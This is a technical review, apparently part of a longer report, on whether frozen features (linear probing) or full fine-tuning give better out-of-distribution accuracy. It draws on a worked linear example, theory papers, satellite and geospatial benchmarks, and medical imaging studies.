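The true function is x₁ + x₂, so w\* = (1, 1). x₂ is zero in all the training data but varies in the OOD data. The pretrained feature is b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ and b₂ positive and b₁² + b₂² = 1. The head is a single number v that starts at 0.

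Linear probing must make the weight on x₁ equal to 1, so it sets v = 1/b₁. The weight on x₂ is then b₂/b₁, whether or not that is correct.

Full fine-tuning leaves b₂ alone, because x₂ never varies in training. It changes b₁ to a new value b while preserving the difference between v² and b², which gives v² = b² − b₁². It stops when it fits the training data, at vb = 1. Solving the two equations gives

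b² = (b₁² + √(b₁⁴ + 4)) / 2

and a weight on x₂ of b₂/b. Since b is always larger than b₁, full fine-tuning always gives x₂ less weight than linear probing does.

The table compares three pretrained features. The true weight on x₂ is 1, and the OOD error is the distance from it.

| Pretrained feature | ε | Weight on x₂, linear probing | Weight on x₂, full fine-tuning | OOD error, linear probing | OOD error, full fine-tuning |
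|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: (1, 1)/√2 | 0 | 1 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Too sensitive to x₂: (1, 3)/√10 | 0.46 | 3 | 0.925 | 2 | 0.075 |
| Too insensitive to x₂: (3, 1)/√10 | 0.46 | 0.333 | 0.254 | 0.667 | 0.746 |

With the correct feature, linear probing is perfect and full fine-tuning is not, as the theorem requires. The two incorrect features have the same feature error, but linear probing does better with one and full fine-tuning does better with the other. Even an exact measure of feature error would therefore not be enough to choose between the methods. The choice also depends on whether the features exaggerate or understate the directions missing from the training data.

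The over-sensitive feature shows how freezing can hurt extrapolation. Its response to x₁ is weak, so linear probing needs a large head to fit the training data, which triples the weight on x₂. Full fine-tuning can keep the head small by strengthening the response to x₁ instead. The upper bound for linear probing reflects this problem through the factor 1/(cos θ_in)², which equals 1/b₁² here. This factor is 10 for the over-sensitive feature and 1.1 for the insensitive one.

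In this example, full fine-tuning does better than linear probing when b₂/b₁ exceeds about 1.28. Below that ratio it does worse, but by at most 0.375. Linear probing can do worse than full fine-tuning by any amount, because its weight on x₂ grows without bound as b₁ approaches zero.

Both methods fit the training data perfectly in all three cases and have zero ID error, so no validation set drawn from the training distribution could show which method will fail. The theorem about ID accuracy doesn't apply because a single feature is enough to fit a single training direction. Linear probing leaves no training error, so the fine-tuning stage of LP-FT changes nothing and LP-FT has the same error as linear probing.

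Full fine-tuning succeeds on the over-sensitive feature because pretraining gives x₂ too much weight and fine-tuning takes some away. Kumar and colleagues considered this kind of cancellation unlikely. With thousands of directions, the errors would rarely all be exaggerations of real effects. But full fine-tuning can have the lower OOD error even when some errors are entirely spurious. Suppose a third input, x₃, also never varies in training and has no effect on the true answer, and the pretrained feature is (1, 1, 1)/√3. Linear probing then learns the weights (1, 1, 1), with an OOD error of 1. Full fine-tuning learns (1, 0.53, 0.53), with an error of 0.71, because reducing the spurious weight on x₃ helps more than reducing the correct weight on x₂ hurts. If the feature's response to x₃ were less than about half its response to x₂, linear probing would have the lower error.

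Full fine-tuning thus reduces reliance here on whatever pretraining implies about unseen directions. This lowers accuracy when the features are right and raises it when they are mostly wrong. The size of the reduction also depends on the scale of the features. If the over-sensitive feature were ten times as long, full fine-tuning would hardly change it, and the weight on x₂ would be 2.99, close to linear probing's 3. Two backbones with equally good features could therefore respond differently to the same fine-tuning recipe.

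### How different is the new task?

Several other theories compare frozen and retrained features without an ID-OOD shift. In their setup, a model is pretrained on a source task, adapted to a target task and tested on new examples from that target task. Their results therefore concern what this report calls ID accuracy, but they show in much more detail when each method does better.

*Features are fate* (Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff, 2025) analyses a linear network that learns its source task from unlimited data and then receives n examples of the target task. Both tasks are linear functions of the same d inputs, with unit-length weight vectors separated by an angle θ. The inputs have the same distribution in both tasks, so only the labelling rule differs.

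If pretraining starts from very small weights, all the features collapse onto the single direction that the source task needs. Linear probing can then predict only multiples of the source function. Its expected error is

sin²θ + (σ² + sin²θ) / (n − 2)

where σ² is the variance of the label noise. More examples shrink the second term but never the first. The irreducible error sin²θ is the part of the target function that the frozen features cannot express. Penalizing large head weights only makes the error worse.

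Full fine-tuning has no such floor. Without label noise, Tahir and colleagues' formula for its error simplifies to 2(1 − n/d)(1 − cos θ) for n below d, and the error reaches zero at n = d. With almost no data, full fine-tuning does worse than linear probing because it starts from the source model, including its head, and has hardly moved from it. Linear probing needs only a few examples to learn the best multiple of the source function. Setting the two errors equal shows that full fine-tuning has the lower error once n/d exceeds (1 − cos θ)/2. The table, also this reference's own calculation, gives some values for large d and no noise.

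| Angle between the tasks | Irreducible error of linear probing | Examples per input dimension at which full fine-tuning takes the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 45° | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 60° | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 90° | 1.00 | 0.50 |

In this model, a less similar task needs more examples before retraining outperforms freezing the features, because full fine-tuning has to move further from the source model. But with enough examples, the gain from retraining is also larger.

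With label noise of σ = 0.2 and an angle of 30°, the same formulas give full fine-tuning an error of 0.17 at n/d = 0.5, which beats linear probing's 0.25. Fine-tuning's error rises to 0.39 at n/d = 0.9, then drops to 0.04 at n/d = 2. This pattern is known as double descent. Near n = d, the network can only just fit every noisy label exactly, and doing so makes its weights very inaccurate. Adding data can therefore reverse the ranking of the two methods twice, at least without regularization.

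The error floor of sin²θ applies only when the features have collapsed completely. In *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) study how it changes when pretraining is less extreme. Their "fine-tuning" trains only the last layer on frozen features, which this report calls linear probing. In the extreme case they find the same floor, written as 1 − α² with α = cos θ. With milder pretraining, the network favours the source direction but still responds somewhat to every other direction, and a head can use that response. For an angle of 60° and half as many examples as input dimensions, their formula gives an error of 0.43 for one moderate strength of pretraining, compared with 0.75 after complete collapse.

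Too little source data can limit linear probing even when the source and target tasks are identical, because the collapsed feature mixes the true source direction with noise. If there are half as many source examples as input dimensions and the noise is unrelated to the target, linear probing's error cannot fall below 0.5. More labelled target data cannot remove this error, just as it cannot remove the error left by good pretraining on a different task.

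*A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers* (2021) shows that the number of examples fine-tuning needs depends on both the distance between the tasks and whether they differ along directions in which the target inputs vary a lot or a little. The same holds for OOD error in the example with two inputs, where two features with equal ε gave opposite results.

### How much labelled data does retraining need?

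Gerace, Saglietti and colleagues (2022) find a similar pattern in nonlinear networks in *Probing transfer learning with a model of synthetic correlated datasets*. They generate artificial source and target data from hidden factors and control how strongly the two tasks correlate. They train a two-layer network on the source task, then train a new head on its frozen first layer. In some runs they then train both layers, and because this stage starts from the trained head, it corresponds to LP-FT.

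Phase diagrams of the results show task correlation on one axis and the amount of target data on the other. Retraining the features helps when the correlation is low and target data are plentiful. With few examples, retraining overfits and does worse than freezing. When the tasks are nearly unrelated, frozen features can do even worse than a first layer of random weights, because they are specialized for the source task.

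Gerace and colleagues found much the same with handwritten letters. The source task was to separate A, B, E and L from C, H, J and S, and the target task replaced E with F and J with I. With few target examples, the frozen features beat a network trained from scratch by up to 15%, and retraining them did not help. Retraining helped modestly when there were many examples. The swaps changed only a quarter of the letters, so the frozen features still suited most of the target task.

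Another set of simulations varied the number of hidden factors in each task while keeping the amount of target data small. Retraining hurt when the target had fewer factors than the source and helped slightly when it had more. In that case, the source task could not have taught the network all the features the target needs. Missing features can therefore justify retraining even with few labels.

Retraining doesn't always need more data than keeping features frozen. In contrast to the results above, Lauditi and colleagues found that letting the features change helped when target data were scarce, and that on one artificial task a strong tendency to change them could hurt when data were plentiful. The results probably conflict because the networks had to learn different kinds of functions. Some of Lauditi and colleagues' targets are polynomials that depend on only one direction of the input.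 A network that can change its features may find that direction from few examples, while fixed features would need many more to approximate the same function.

In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) make this dependence explicit for a simplified linear network in which every input dimension has its own pair of weights, one in each layer. Many weight settings fit the target data, and gradient descent ends at the one with the lowest implicit penalty. They derive that penalty exactly and describe it by two numbers, the ℓ-order and the pretraining dependence. The ℓ-order is 1 if the penalty strongly favours solutions that use few dimensions and 2 if it doesn't. The pretraining dependence is −1 if the penalty is much lower for using dimensions that were important in pretraining and 0 if pretraining makes no difference.

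Anguita and colleagues prove that the sum of these numbers lies between 1 and 2. A network with a pretraining dependence of −1 must therefore have an ℓ-order of 2, which means that a network that reuses its pretrained features as fully as possible cannot also be good at picking out a few important dimensions. Intermediate settings achieve some of both, and the best one depends on how many dimensions the two tasks share and how few the target task needs.

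They also weakened the pretraining by reducing its data. When pretraining data were plentiful and the tasks used the same dimensions, settings that encouraged the features to change made the results worse. When data were more limited, the same settings could improve the results because the network could correct what it had only partly learned. This result is the closest theoretical counterpart to the MoCo-v1 experiment. With very little pretraining data, the settings hardly mattered because there was almost nothing to reuse.

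Someone who downloads a pretrained model can't change most of these settings, because they concern the initial weights before pretraining, but can choose the scale of the new head. Anguita and colleagues pretrained a ResNet on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and fine-tuned it on the other two. A smaller initial head improved accuracy on the new classes with a moderate number of examples. But in Kumar and colleagues' theorem, a head near zero is badly aligned, so fine-tuning distorts good features. A smaller head that improves accuracy on the target task may therefore reduce accuracy under a further shift.

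In *The Power and Limitation of Pretraining-Finetuning for Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2022) study problems where the inputs differ between source and target but the relationship between inputs and labels is similar. For a large class of these problems, pretraining on the order of N² source examples is as effective as training on N target examples. Fine-tuning on even a little target data can drastically reduce the amount of source data needed. Their model has no separate head and features, so it doesn't compare freezing with retraining, but the results suggest that a small labelled set from an unfamiliar domain can replace a great deal of pretraining on other domains.

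### What carries over to a further shift

Features that cannot express the target function on the training distribution generally cannot express it on a shifted one either, so linear probing still has some error there. Full fine-tuning can repair the features only in the directions in which the training inputs vary, which form the subspace S. In the linear model, if the OOD inputs vary equally in all directions, the squared OOD error is the sum of the errors inside and outside S. Full fine-tuning can remove the error inside S, while linear probing keeps it. Full fine-tuning therefore has lower OOD error than linear probing if the error it removes inside S is larger than any extra error it makes outside S.

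The theories of transfer cover only the inside part. They imply that it is larger when the tasks differ more or the pretraining is weaker, and that full fine-tuning needs enough labelled data to remove it. The outside part can favour either method, as the example with two inputs shows.

Frozen features can also lead to an error that appears only after the shift. *Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) analyses linear probing on features from principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which unlabelled data vary most and discards the rest. If a discarded direction helps determine the label and is correlated with a retained one in the training data, the head's weight on the retained direction includes the discarded one's effect. The paper calls this leaked signal.

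Suppose, for example, that car parks help to identify shopping centres, but the frozen features capture only roads, which usually appear with car parks in the training images. The head then gives roads extra weight as a stand-in for car parks. This improves predictions on new images of the same kind, but makes them worse in a region with roads and few car parks.

The formulas of Njaradi and colleagues separate these effects. Leaked signal raises the error in the learned weights, but it partly offsets the missing information when the test data have the same correlations as the training data. If the shift removes the correlations and leaves every direction with equal variance, the OOD prediction error equals the error in the weights (apart from label noise), so the leak only increases it. Keeping more dimensions can reduce this increase by leaving less signal to leak. On data without a shift,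 Njaradi and colleagues find that many dimensions work best when pretraining data are limited, and very few work best when pretraining data are abundant but labels are scarce.

A large ID accuracy lead for full fine-tuning suggests that the frozen features lack something the task needs, but it doesn't measure errors outside S or the accuracy lost when correlations break. On the satellite task, full fine-tuning was more accurate ID but less accurate OOD.

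## Does full fine-tuning win on satellite images?

In the best-known satellite result, on the FMoW task of Kumar and colleagues, full fine-tuning was 7.4 points more accurate than linear probing on new North American images but 4.6 points less accurate on African and European ones. The lower accuracy on African and European images is surprising because most widely used backbones learned from ground-level photographs, which seems to favor full fine-tuning on satellite images.

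That OOD lead is somewhat uncertain. It is only slightly larger than the ±3.5-point confidence interval on full fine-tuning's score, and it disappeared when Kumar and colleagues chose the settings by OOD accuracy. The result is also a poor test of unfamiliar domains, because the backbone had been pretrained on FMoW images. A proper test needs a backbone pretrained on few or no satellite images.

### FMoW with backbones trained on photographs

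*Accuracy on the Line* plots the OOD accuracy of many models against their ID accuracy. On many benchmarks the points fall close to a line, and a model is unusually robust only if it lies above that line. Linear probes on CLIP lie above the line on CIFAR-10 but close to it on FMoW. Fine-tuning other pretrained models on FMoW raises both accuracies along the same line. The paper suggests that the results for CLIP differ because its web images show far more of the objects in CIFAR-10 than of the scenes in FMoW.

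Full fine-tuning usually has higher ID accuracy than linear probing, so if both methods lie on the same line, it usually has higher OOD accuracy too. This is an inference from the trend, since the FMoW plot doesn't compare the two methods on the same CLIP backbone. The shift also differs, because in this version of FMoW the training images come from the whole world and the OOD images from later years. A model is therefore trained on labelled African images before it is tested on Africa.

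Kumar, Shen and colleagues used the later split in their study of optimizers, training on images from 2002 to 2012 and testing OOD performance on African images from 2017. The table gives their results for full fine-tuning with AdamW, in percent, sorted by ID accuracy. None of the seven backbones had specialised satellite pretraining.

| Backbone | Pretraining data | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT ResNet-50 | ImageNet-21k | 65.1 | 33.8 |
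| DINO ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 66.0 | 35.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k | 66.4 | 35.9 |
| BiT ResNet-101 | ImageNet-21k | 67.0 | 37.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21k | 68.8 | 38.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Web images with text | 70.1 | 40.7 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Web images with text | 74.5 | 48.3 |

The OOD column has the same order as the ID column. Kumar, Shen and colleagues didn't test linear probing, but a method with ID accuracy several points lower would have to break this pattern to do best on the African images. Freezing the first layer raised the OOD accuracy of SGD by only 1.8 points on FMoW, averaged over the seven backbones, compared with almost 5 points over all five benchmarks.

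Milder restraint still seems worthwhile on FMoW, even for a backbone trained on web images. Morelli and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 and measured OOD accuracy in the region where the model did worst. Their sparse-autoencoder method had the highest OOD accuracy and tied for the best ID accuracy, and the simple penalty on feature changes matched it. Weight interpolation worked best at α = 0.9, very close to the fully fine-tuned weights. CLIP therefore had to change a good deal to learn this task, and penalizing feature changes did not prevent it from doing so.

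### Countries left out of the training data

Since about 2022, researchers have built geospatial foundation models, which are backbones pretrained on large archives of satellite data. Most of their tasks are segmentation, where the model labels every pixel and the head is called a decoder. A common score is mIoU, the area where prediction and truth overlap divided by the total area the two cover, averaged over the classes.

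Marti Escofet, Blumenstiel and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison of linear probing, LoRA and full fine-tuning on unseen countries in *Fine-tune Smarter, Not Harder*. They adapted four geospatial backbones to two tasks. The first was mapping water in images of floods around the world, with 252 images for training and 15 from Bolivia held out. The second was assigning pixels to 19 types of land cover, with 4,690 images for training and 807 from Austria and Ireland held out. They tuned the learning rate for each combination of backbone, method and task, then ran the training five times. All methods used the same linear decoder and only optical bands.

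The table gives the mean mIoU in percent on the held-out countries. DeCUR is a convolutional network, and they tested LoRA only on transformers.

| Backbone | Bolivia: linear probing | Bolivia: LoRA | Bolivia: full fine-tuning | Austria and Ireland: linear probing | Austria and Ireland: LoRA | Austria and Ireland: full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeCUR | 74.8 | – | 85.8 | 23.3 | – | 27.6 |
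| Clay | 84.9 | 88.9 | 88.3 | 24.4 | 28.4 | 29.1 |
| Prithvi 1.0 | 79.6 | 61.3 | 74.2 | 24.0 | 24.1 | 24.5 |
| Prithvi 2.0 | 83.2 | 87.6 | 82.1 | 24.9 | 30.2 | 28.1 |

Full fine-tuning beat linear probing with all four backbones in Austria and Ireland, although the half-point difference for Prithvi 1.0 is about the size of the variation between runs. In Bolivia, each method did better with two backbones. Linear probing won clearly there only with Prithvi 1.0, since its lead with Prithvi 2.0 is within the variation between runs.

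The size of the ID-OOD shift may explain part of the difference between the two tasks. Marti Escofet and colleagues measured the distance from each image's features to those of the nearest training image. With Prithvi 2.0's pretrained features, the Bolivian images were 59% farther away than the ordinary test images, and the Austrian and Irish images were 14% farther. So freezing did relatively better on the larger shift, as Kumar and colleagues would expect.

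Frozen features also suit some tasks better than others. On ordinary land-cover test images, linear probing trailed full fine-tuning by 5 to 8 points. On ordinary flood images, it trailed by at most 2 points with the three transformers. With DeCUR, it trailed by 6 points on ordinary flood images and by 11 in Bolivia. Water is easy to recognize in optical bands, so freezing the features hurts performance less on floods.

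LoRA's results show that training few weights doesn't guarantee robustness. LoRA scored best in Bolivia with Clay and Prithvi 2.0, but with Prithvi 1.0 it scored 18 points below linear probing. This gap didn't appear in the ID scores. On ordinary flood images, LoRA, linear probing and full fine-tuning were within 0.6 points of one another, with LoRA slightly ahead. However, the Bolivian test has only 15 images from one country, so it is a weak basis for ranking the methods in general.

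### Was the frozen model's decoder too weak?

A linear decoder can make frozen features look worse than they are. Full fine-tuning can compensate for a simple decoder by changing the backbone, which linear probing leaves fixed. On a dataset of cashew plantations in Benin, for example, Marti Escofet and colleagues found that Prithvi 2.0 reached 27% with linear probing and 81% with full fine-tuning. They also found that with a larger decoder, freezing was workable for simple tasks such as mapping water but still lost accuracy on harder ones such as telling crops apart.

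In *Auditing GeoFM Evaluation for Field-Extent Segmentation*, Pant (2026) removed this disadvantage by giving the frozen and fine-tuned backbones the same four-stage convolutional decoder. The task was to decide whether each pixel lies inside a farm field. Pant trained Prithvi 2.0 and TerraMind, another geospatial model, on one of six countries at a time, with ten random seeds for each setting. The score was AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random field pixel above a random pixel outside any field, so guessing gives 0.5.

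Within the training country, the frozen and fine-tuned versions were equivalent to within 0.02 in 9 of 12 cases. In Kenya, full fine-tuning led by 0.117 with Prithvi and 0.097 with TerraMind. Full fine-tuning had seemed better in earlier runs largely because it was compared with a linear probe. In Vietnam, for instance, Prithvi scored 0.929 with a linear probe, 0.955 with the larger decoder on frozen features and 0.958 with full fine-tuning.

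Pant then tested every model on the other five countries, which gives 30 transfers.

| Model | Mean AUROC, all 30 transfers | Mean AUROC, 20 transfers without Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Prithvi 2.0, frozen | 0.767 | 0.816 |
| Prithvi 2.0, full fine-tuning | 0.780 | 0.810 |
| TerraMind, frozen | 0.781 | 0.839 |
| TerraMind, full fine-tuning | 0.781 | 0.813 |
| U-Net, no pretraining | 0.826 | 0.842 |

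Across all transfers, full fine-tuning was slightly better with Prithvi and no different with TerraMind. Freezing did better with both models only when Pant excluded Kenya. Pant decided to do this after seeing Kenya's results, and labelled the analysis exploratory for that reason. Judging from the averages, full fine-tuning led by about 0.05 on transfers to and from Kenya.

Only about 0.1% of the Kenyan pixels lie inside a mapped field, and there were 155 training images. Pant suggests that the frozen features may not expose the information required for the task when fields are so rare, but doesn't treat this as established. In a control experiment in Cambodia, where fields cover 23% of the pixels, cutting the training set to as few as 11 images reduced performance only slightly. That experiment used full fine-tuning, however, so it doesn't show how well a frozen backbone would perform with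 so few images.

The U-Net, a convolutional network trained from scratch, had the highest AUROC on both sets of transfers. Frozen TerraMind scored 0.02 higher than the U-Net on the overlap between predicted and true fields, but neither backbone's pretraining gave a large or consistent advantage on this task. Since the pretrained features added so little, it is unsurprising that preserving them rather than changing them made only a small difference.

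Across a wider range of shifts, the choice of method seems to have little effect on how much accuracy a model loses. *EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, 2026) tested eight geospatial models on 11 tasks with changes of place, time, sensor, scale or data source. Scores were about 20% lower OOD regardless of architecture, pretraining or fine-tuning strategy, and general vision models and networks without pretraining were about as robust as the geospatial ones. If both methods lose a similar fraction, the one with the better ID score will usually stay ahead OOD, as happens on FMoW with backbones trained on photographs. An average over many tasks can hide exceptions such as Prithvi 1.0 in Bolivia.

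### TerraMind and THOR on ordinary test data

Most geospatial benchmarks don't include a deliberate distribution shift. *RSPDBench* (2026) counts *PANGAEA*, one of the most widely used, among these and contrasts it with benchmarks such as *EarthShift* and *GeoCrossBench*, which tests models on other sensors and bands. A shift can change how models rank. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) re-tested geospatial backbones under simulated changes in the images, and their order changed substantially under most conditions. *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models for Agriculture Applications* (Shang, 2026) also calls for evaluating models region by region.

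The most detailed comparison of frozen and retrained geospatial backbones uses ordinary test splits, so it mainly concerns ID performance. *Now We Know?* (Schindlegger, Bounegta and colleagues, 2026) compared TerraMind with THOR in more than 800 runs. Both models were pretrained on Sentinel-1 radar and Sentinel-2 optical images, and THOR was also pretrained on Sentinel-3 images, which have much coarser pixels. THOR lets users choose the size of the square patches it cuts each image into. Smaller patches preserve more detail but need far more computation.

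The table shows each full-size model's best result with a frozen backbone and its best result with a fully fine-tuned one. The scores are mIoU except for snow, where they are prediction errors and lower is better.

| Task | TerraMind, frozen | TerraMind, full fine-tuning | THOR, frozen | THOR, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floods | 0.904 | 0.910 | 0.907 | 0.904 |
| Burn scars | 0.828 | 0.891 | 0.837 | 0.865 |
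| Cocoa farms and mines | 0.813 | 0.817 | 0.820 | 0.821 |
| Sea ice | 0.504 | 0.668 | 0.642 | 0.873 |
| Snow cover (error) | 9.19 | 8.96 | 6.78 | 5.92 |

Full fine-tuning won 17 of 20 comparisons, counting the smaller versions of both models. Many of the margins are tiny, and nearly all runs used one random seed. Schindlegger and colleagues warn that differences below about one point may not be reproducible. The clear gains were on burn scars and sea ice, and on snow for THOR.

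On sea ice, the best method depended on THOR's patch size. These are the mIoU scores with UperNet, a decoder that combines features from several layers.

| Patch width in pixels | Frozen | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.642 | 0.873 |
| 8 | 0.618 | 0.833 |
| 16 | 0.619 | 0.569 |
| 32 | 0.581 | 0.540 |

Schindlegger and colleagues suggest that a backbone with coarse patches has too little spatial detail to adapt to, so fine-tuning damages its features. But with a linear decoder and 16-pixel patches, full fine-tuning reached 0.730, well above both UperNet results at that size, so the backbone could adapt despite its coarse patches. Schindlegger and colleagues also found signs that the sea-ice training and test sets differ in unstable ways. A similar reversal on floods, with 8-pixel patches, was only half a point.

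On burn scars, full fine-tuning's lead grew with the amount of labelled data, as the theories of transfer predict. With TerraMind, the lead was 0.4 points with 25 training images, 2.3 with 51, 3.5 with 130, 4.7 with 262 and 6.3 with the full training set. On floods, the frozen TerraMind stayed slightly ahead with 13, 26, 63 and 126 images. More labels therefore helped full fine-tuning most on burn scars, where the frozen features left more room for improvement.

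### Radar, extra channels and unfamiliar sensors

The FMoW experiments use ordinary colour images, so they don't show what happens when the input has channels absent from the pretraining photographs. Sentinel-2, for example, records up to 13 bands, including several in the infrared. The first layer of a model pretrained on photographs has weights only for red, green and blue. A developer must supply new weights for any other band, which makes freezing the whole backbone impractical.

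Full fine-tuning can close much of this gap on optical data. Marti Escofet and colleagues fully fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k and compared it with their geospatial backbones on five multispectral datasets. It averaged 67.1% on ordinary test data, between Clay's 66.6% and Prithvi 2.0's 68.1%. In Austria and Ireland it scored 27.1%, higher than any geospatial backbone with linear probing. In Bolivia it scored 82.7%, slightly below Prithvi 2.0 and Clay with linear probing. They didn't test it frozen, so these figures don't show how much freezing would have lowered its scores.

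Removing bands that a model saw in pretraining doesn't by itself favour full fine-tuning over linear probing. When Marti Escofet and colleagues cut the input of DeCUR and Clay to six bands, both methods lost about 1 to 2 points in most cases. Neither could recover the information in the missing bands.

Frozen features can fail almost completely on radar. On the sea-ice task, which uses only radar, TerraMind with a linear decoder scored 0.092 with its encoder frozen and 0.627 after full fine-tuning, the largest gap that Schindlegger and colleagues found for this model. TerraMind's pretraining data included Sentinel-1 radar, so pretraining on a sensor's data does not guarantee useful frozen features. The sea-ice task may depend on distinctions that seldom mattered for the radar images in pretraining.

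The snow task comes closer to testing a sensor that is new to the model. TerraMind had not been pretrained on Sentinel-3 data, so Schindlegger and colleagues fed each Sentinel-3 band into the input for the nearest Sentinel-2 wavelength. Full fine-tuning reduced TerraMind's error by only 3%, compared with 13% for THOR, which had been pretrained on Sentinel-3. The frozen THOR also had a lower error than the fully fine-tuned TerraMind. Pretraining on the sensor may have helped more than full fine-tuning here, although THOR could also use smaller patches.

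Schindlegger and colleagues got opposite results on two tasks using images from airborne sensors, which they reduced from hundreds of narrow bands to a few resembling those of Sentinel-2. For detecting methane leaks on flights left out of training, frozen backbones beat retrained ones for both models. For predicting soil properties from 1,732 training images, full fine-tuning of TerraMind gave the best result. They attribute the difference to the small size of the methane dataset, on which retraining could overfit and overwrite useful spatial features. Both sensors differed greatly from those used in pretraining, so having a new sensor could not by itself have determined which method won.

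### The satellite label or the coverage of pretraining?

Satellite datasets can differ greatly from one another. *PANGAEA* (2024) found that models pretrained on high-resolution images underperformed on coarse multispectral data, while most models pretrained on coarse images fell behind on high-resolution data. *On the Effectiveness of Adaptation Strategies for VLM-Based Federated Learning* (2026) fully fine-tuned CLIP on Sentinel-2 images and tested it on RESISC45, a different collection of overhead scenes. Zero-shot CLIP outperformed the fine-tuned model there by more than 53%. This shows that learning from one kind of satellite image can make a model worse on another, although it is a case of forgetting rather than a loss of OOD accuracy on one task.

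Whether pretraining covered similar images explains the FMoW results better than the label "satellite images" does. Freezing the backbone gave better OOD performance than full fine-tuning when the backbone had been pretrained on FMoW images, while linear probes on CLIP showed no special robustness. But the two experiments used different splits and the first result was fragile, so this contrast is suggestive at best.

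Geographic coverage doesn't explain the results of the newer models. Prithvi 1.0 was pretrained only on images of the United States, yet freezing had its clearest win with that model, in Bolivia. Prithvi 2.0 was pretrained on images of the whole world and is more than three times as large. Switching from Prithvi 1.0 to 2.0 raised linear probing by 3.6 points in Bolivia and full fine-tuning by 7.9. The corresponding gains in Austria and Ireland were 0.8 and 3.6. Broader pretraining and a larger network thus mostly gave full fine-tuning a better starting point, whereas linear probing gained more when Kumar and colleagues replaced MoCo-v1 with the better MoCo-v2.

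Gordon, Belongie and colleagues (2026) studied five environmental tasks with data from around the world and found that pretraining tends to make models more robust when labelled data are limited. This supports starting from a pretrained backbone, but not necessarily freezing it. On satellite images, coverage favours freezing only if the pretrained features also capture the distinctions the task needs. Prithvi 2.0's frozen features nearly captured those distinctions for water, but not for 19 types of land cover.

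## Does full fine-tuning win on medical images?

Full fine-tuning usually beats linear probing on new medical images from the same source as the training data. Results conflict on images from other hospitals, scanners or parts of the body. In 2019 most developers started from backbones trained on everyday photographs, but many can now choose ones trained on medical images.

### From photographs to medical pretraining

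Fully fine-tuning an ImageNet network on medical images was standard practice by 2019. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) tested how much the pretraining contributed. They used two datasets of roughly 200,000 images each. One has retinal photographs, in which the network must detect diabetic eye disease, and the other, CheXpert, has chest X-rays labeled for five conditions. They trained each network from random weights and from ImageNet weights, updating every layer in both cases.

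On the retinal images, pretraining raised the AUROC of a ResNet-50 only from 0.964 to 0.967. A network a twentieth of its size gained nothing from pretraining and still reached 0.958. On the X-rays, pretraining tended to help with two conditions and hurt slightly with the other three. With only 5,000 retinal images, pretraining helped more, raising the ResNet-50 from 0.922 to 0.946. But a smaller network reached 0.936 without pretraining, so part of the apparent benefit came from using a network too large for the data.

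Raghu and colleagues also compared each layer before and after training. Pretrained networks stayed clearly closer to their starting point than randomly initialized networks did, but only in the lowest two layers. This suggests that the higher layers of an ImageNet network contain little that is useful for these tasks, so freezing them would probably not help much. However, the study didn't include a frozen backbone or a test on shifted data.

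Pretraining helped least on large datasets that look very unlike ImageNet. Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, compared four architectures on five datasets. They started each network from ImageNet weights, from random weights with the same mean and variance as the ImageNet weights in every layer, or from ordinary random weights. The first two share weight statistics, so the difference in performance between them shows what the pretrained features contribute. They estimated how far each dataset was from ImageNet with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two image collections in a network's feature space.

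The table shows results for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. The scores are agreement with expert grades for the retina, recall for skin lesions, and AUROC for the rest, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Dataset | Images | FID from ImageNet | ResNet-50, matched statistics | ResNet-50, ImageNet weights | DeiT-S, matched statistics | DeiT-S, ImageNet weights |
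|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 3,662 | 160 | 0.848 | 0.888 | 0.721 | 0.894 |
| Mammograms | 10,239 | 155 | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.895 | 0.949 |
| Skin lesions | 25,331 | 141 | 0.635 | 0.795 | 0.607 | 0.824 |
| Chest X-rays | 224,316 | 181 | 0.794 | 0.800 | 0.734 | 0.792 |
| Lymph-node tissue | 327,680 | 202 | 0.959 | 0.960 | 0.916 | 0.962 |

On the two largest datasets, ImageNet features added almost nothing to the ResNet-50 but about 0.05 to the transformer. Convolutional networks have useful built-in assumptions about images, such as that neighbouring pixels belong together, while transformers have to learn them. Matsoukas and colleagues conclude that pretrained features matter most when there is little data, when the domain distance is small and when the architecture has few such assumptions. The first two factors are hard to separate here because the two largest datasets are also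 the farthest from ImageNet.

These results show that ImageNet features are often a good starting point, but every network in the comparison was fully fine-tuned, so the results aren't evidence for keeping those features fixed.

Pretraining on far more photographs gave larger gains. In *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging*, Mustafa, Loh and colleagues (2021) fully fine-tuned networks with up to 380 million parameters, pretrained on up to 300 million images. Their best model beat a standard ImageNet ResNet-50 by 1.2 points of AUROC on both mammograms and chest X-rays, and by 5.3 points of accuracy on skin conditions. Large-scale pretraining also improved results under distribution shift. The tests included American mammograms for models trained on British ones, chest X-rays from another hospital, and skin images from cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. Better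 pretraining can therefore improve OOD performance even if fine-tuning changes every weight.

Medical foundation models have since reduced the domain distance. In pathology, the main recent change has been to pretrain encoders on pathology images instead of everyday photographs. Virchow2, for example, learned from 1.7 billion small images cut from 3.1 million pathology slides, according to Ammeling, Ganz and colleagues (2025) in *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*. The review *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) explains that developers often freeze the encoder to avoid overfitting, because labelled datasets are small and pathologists usually label a whole slide rather than its parts.

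### Tumour detection at an unseen hospital

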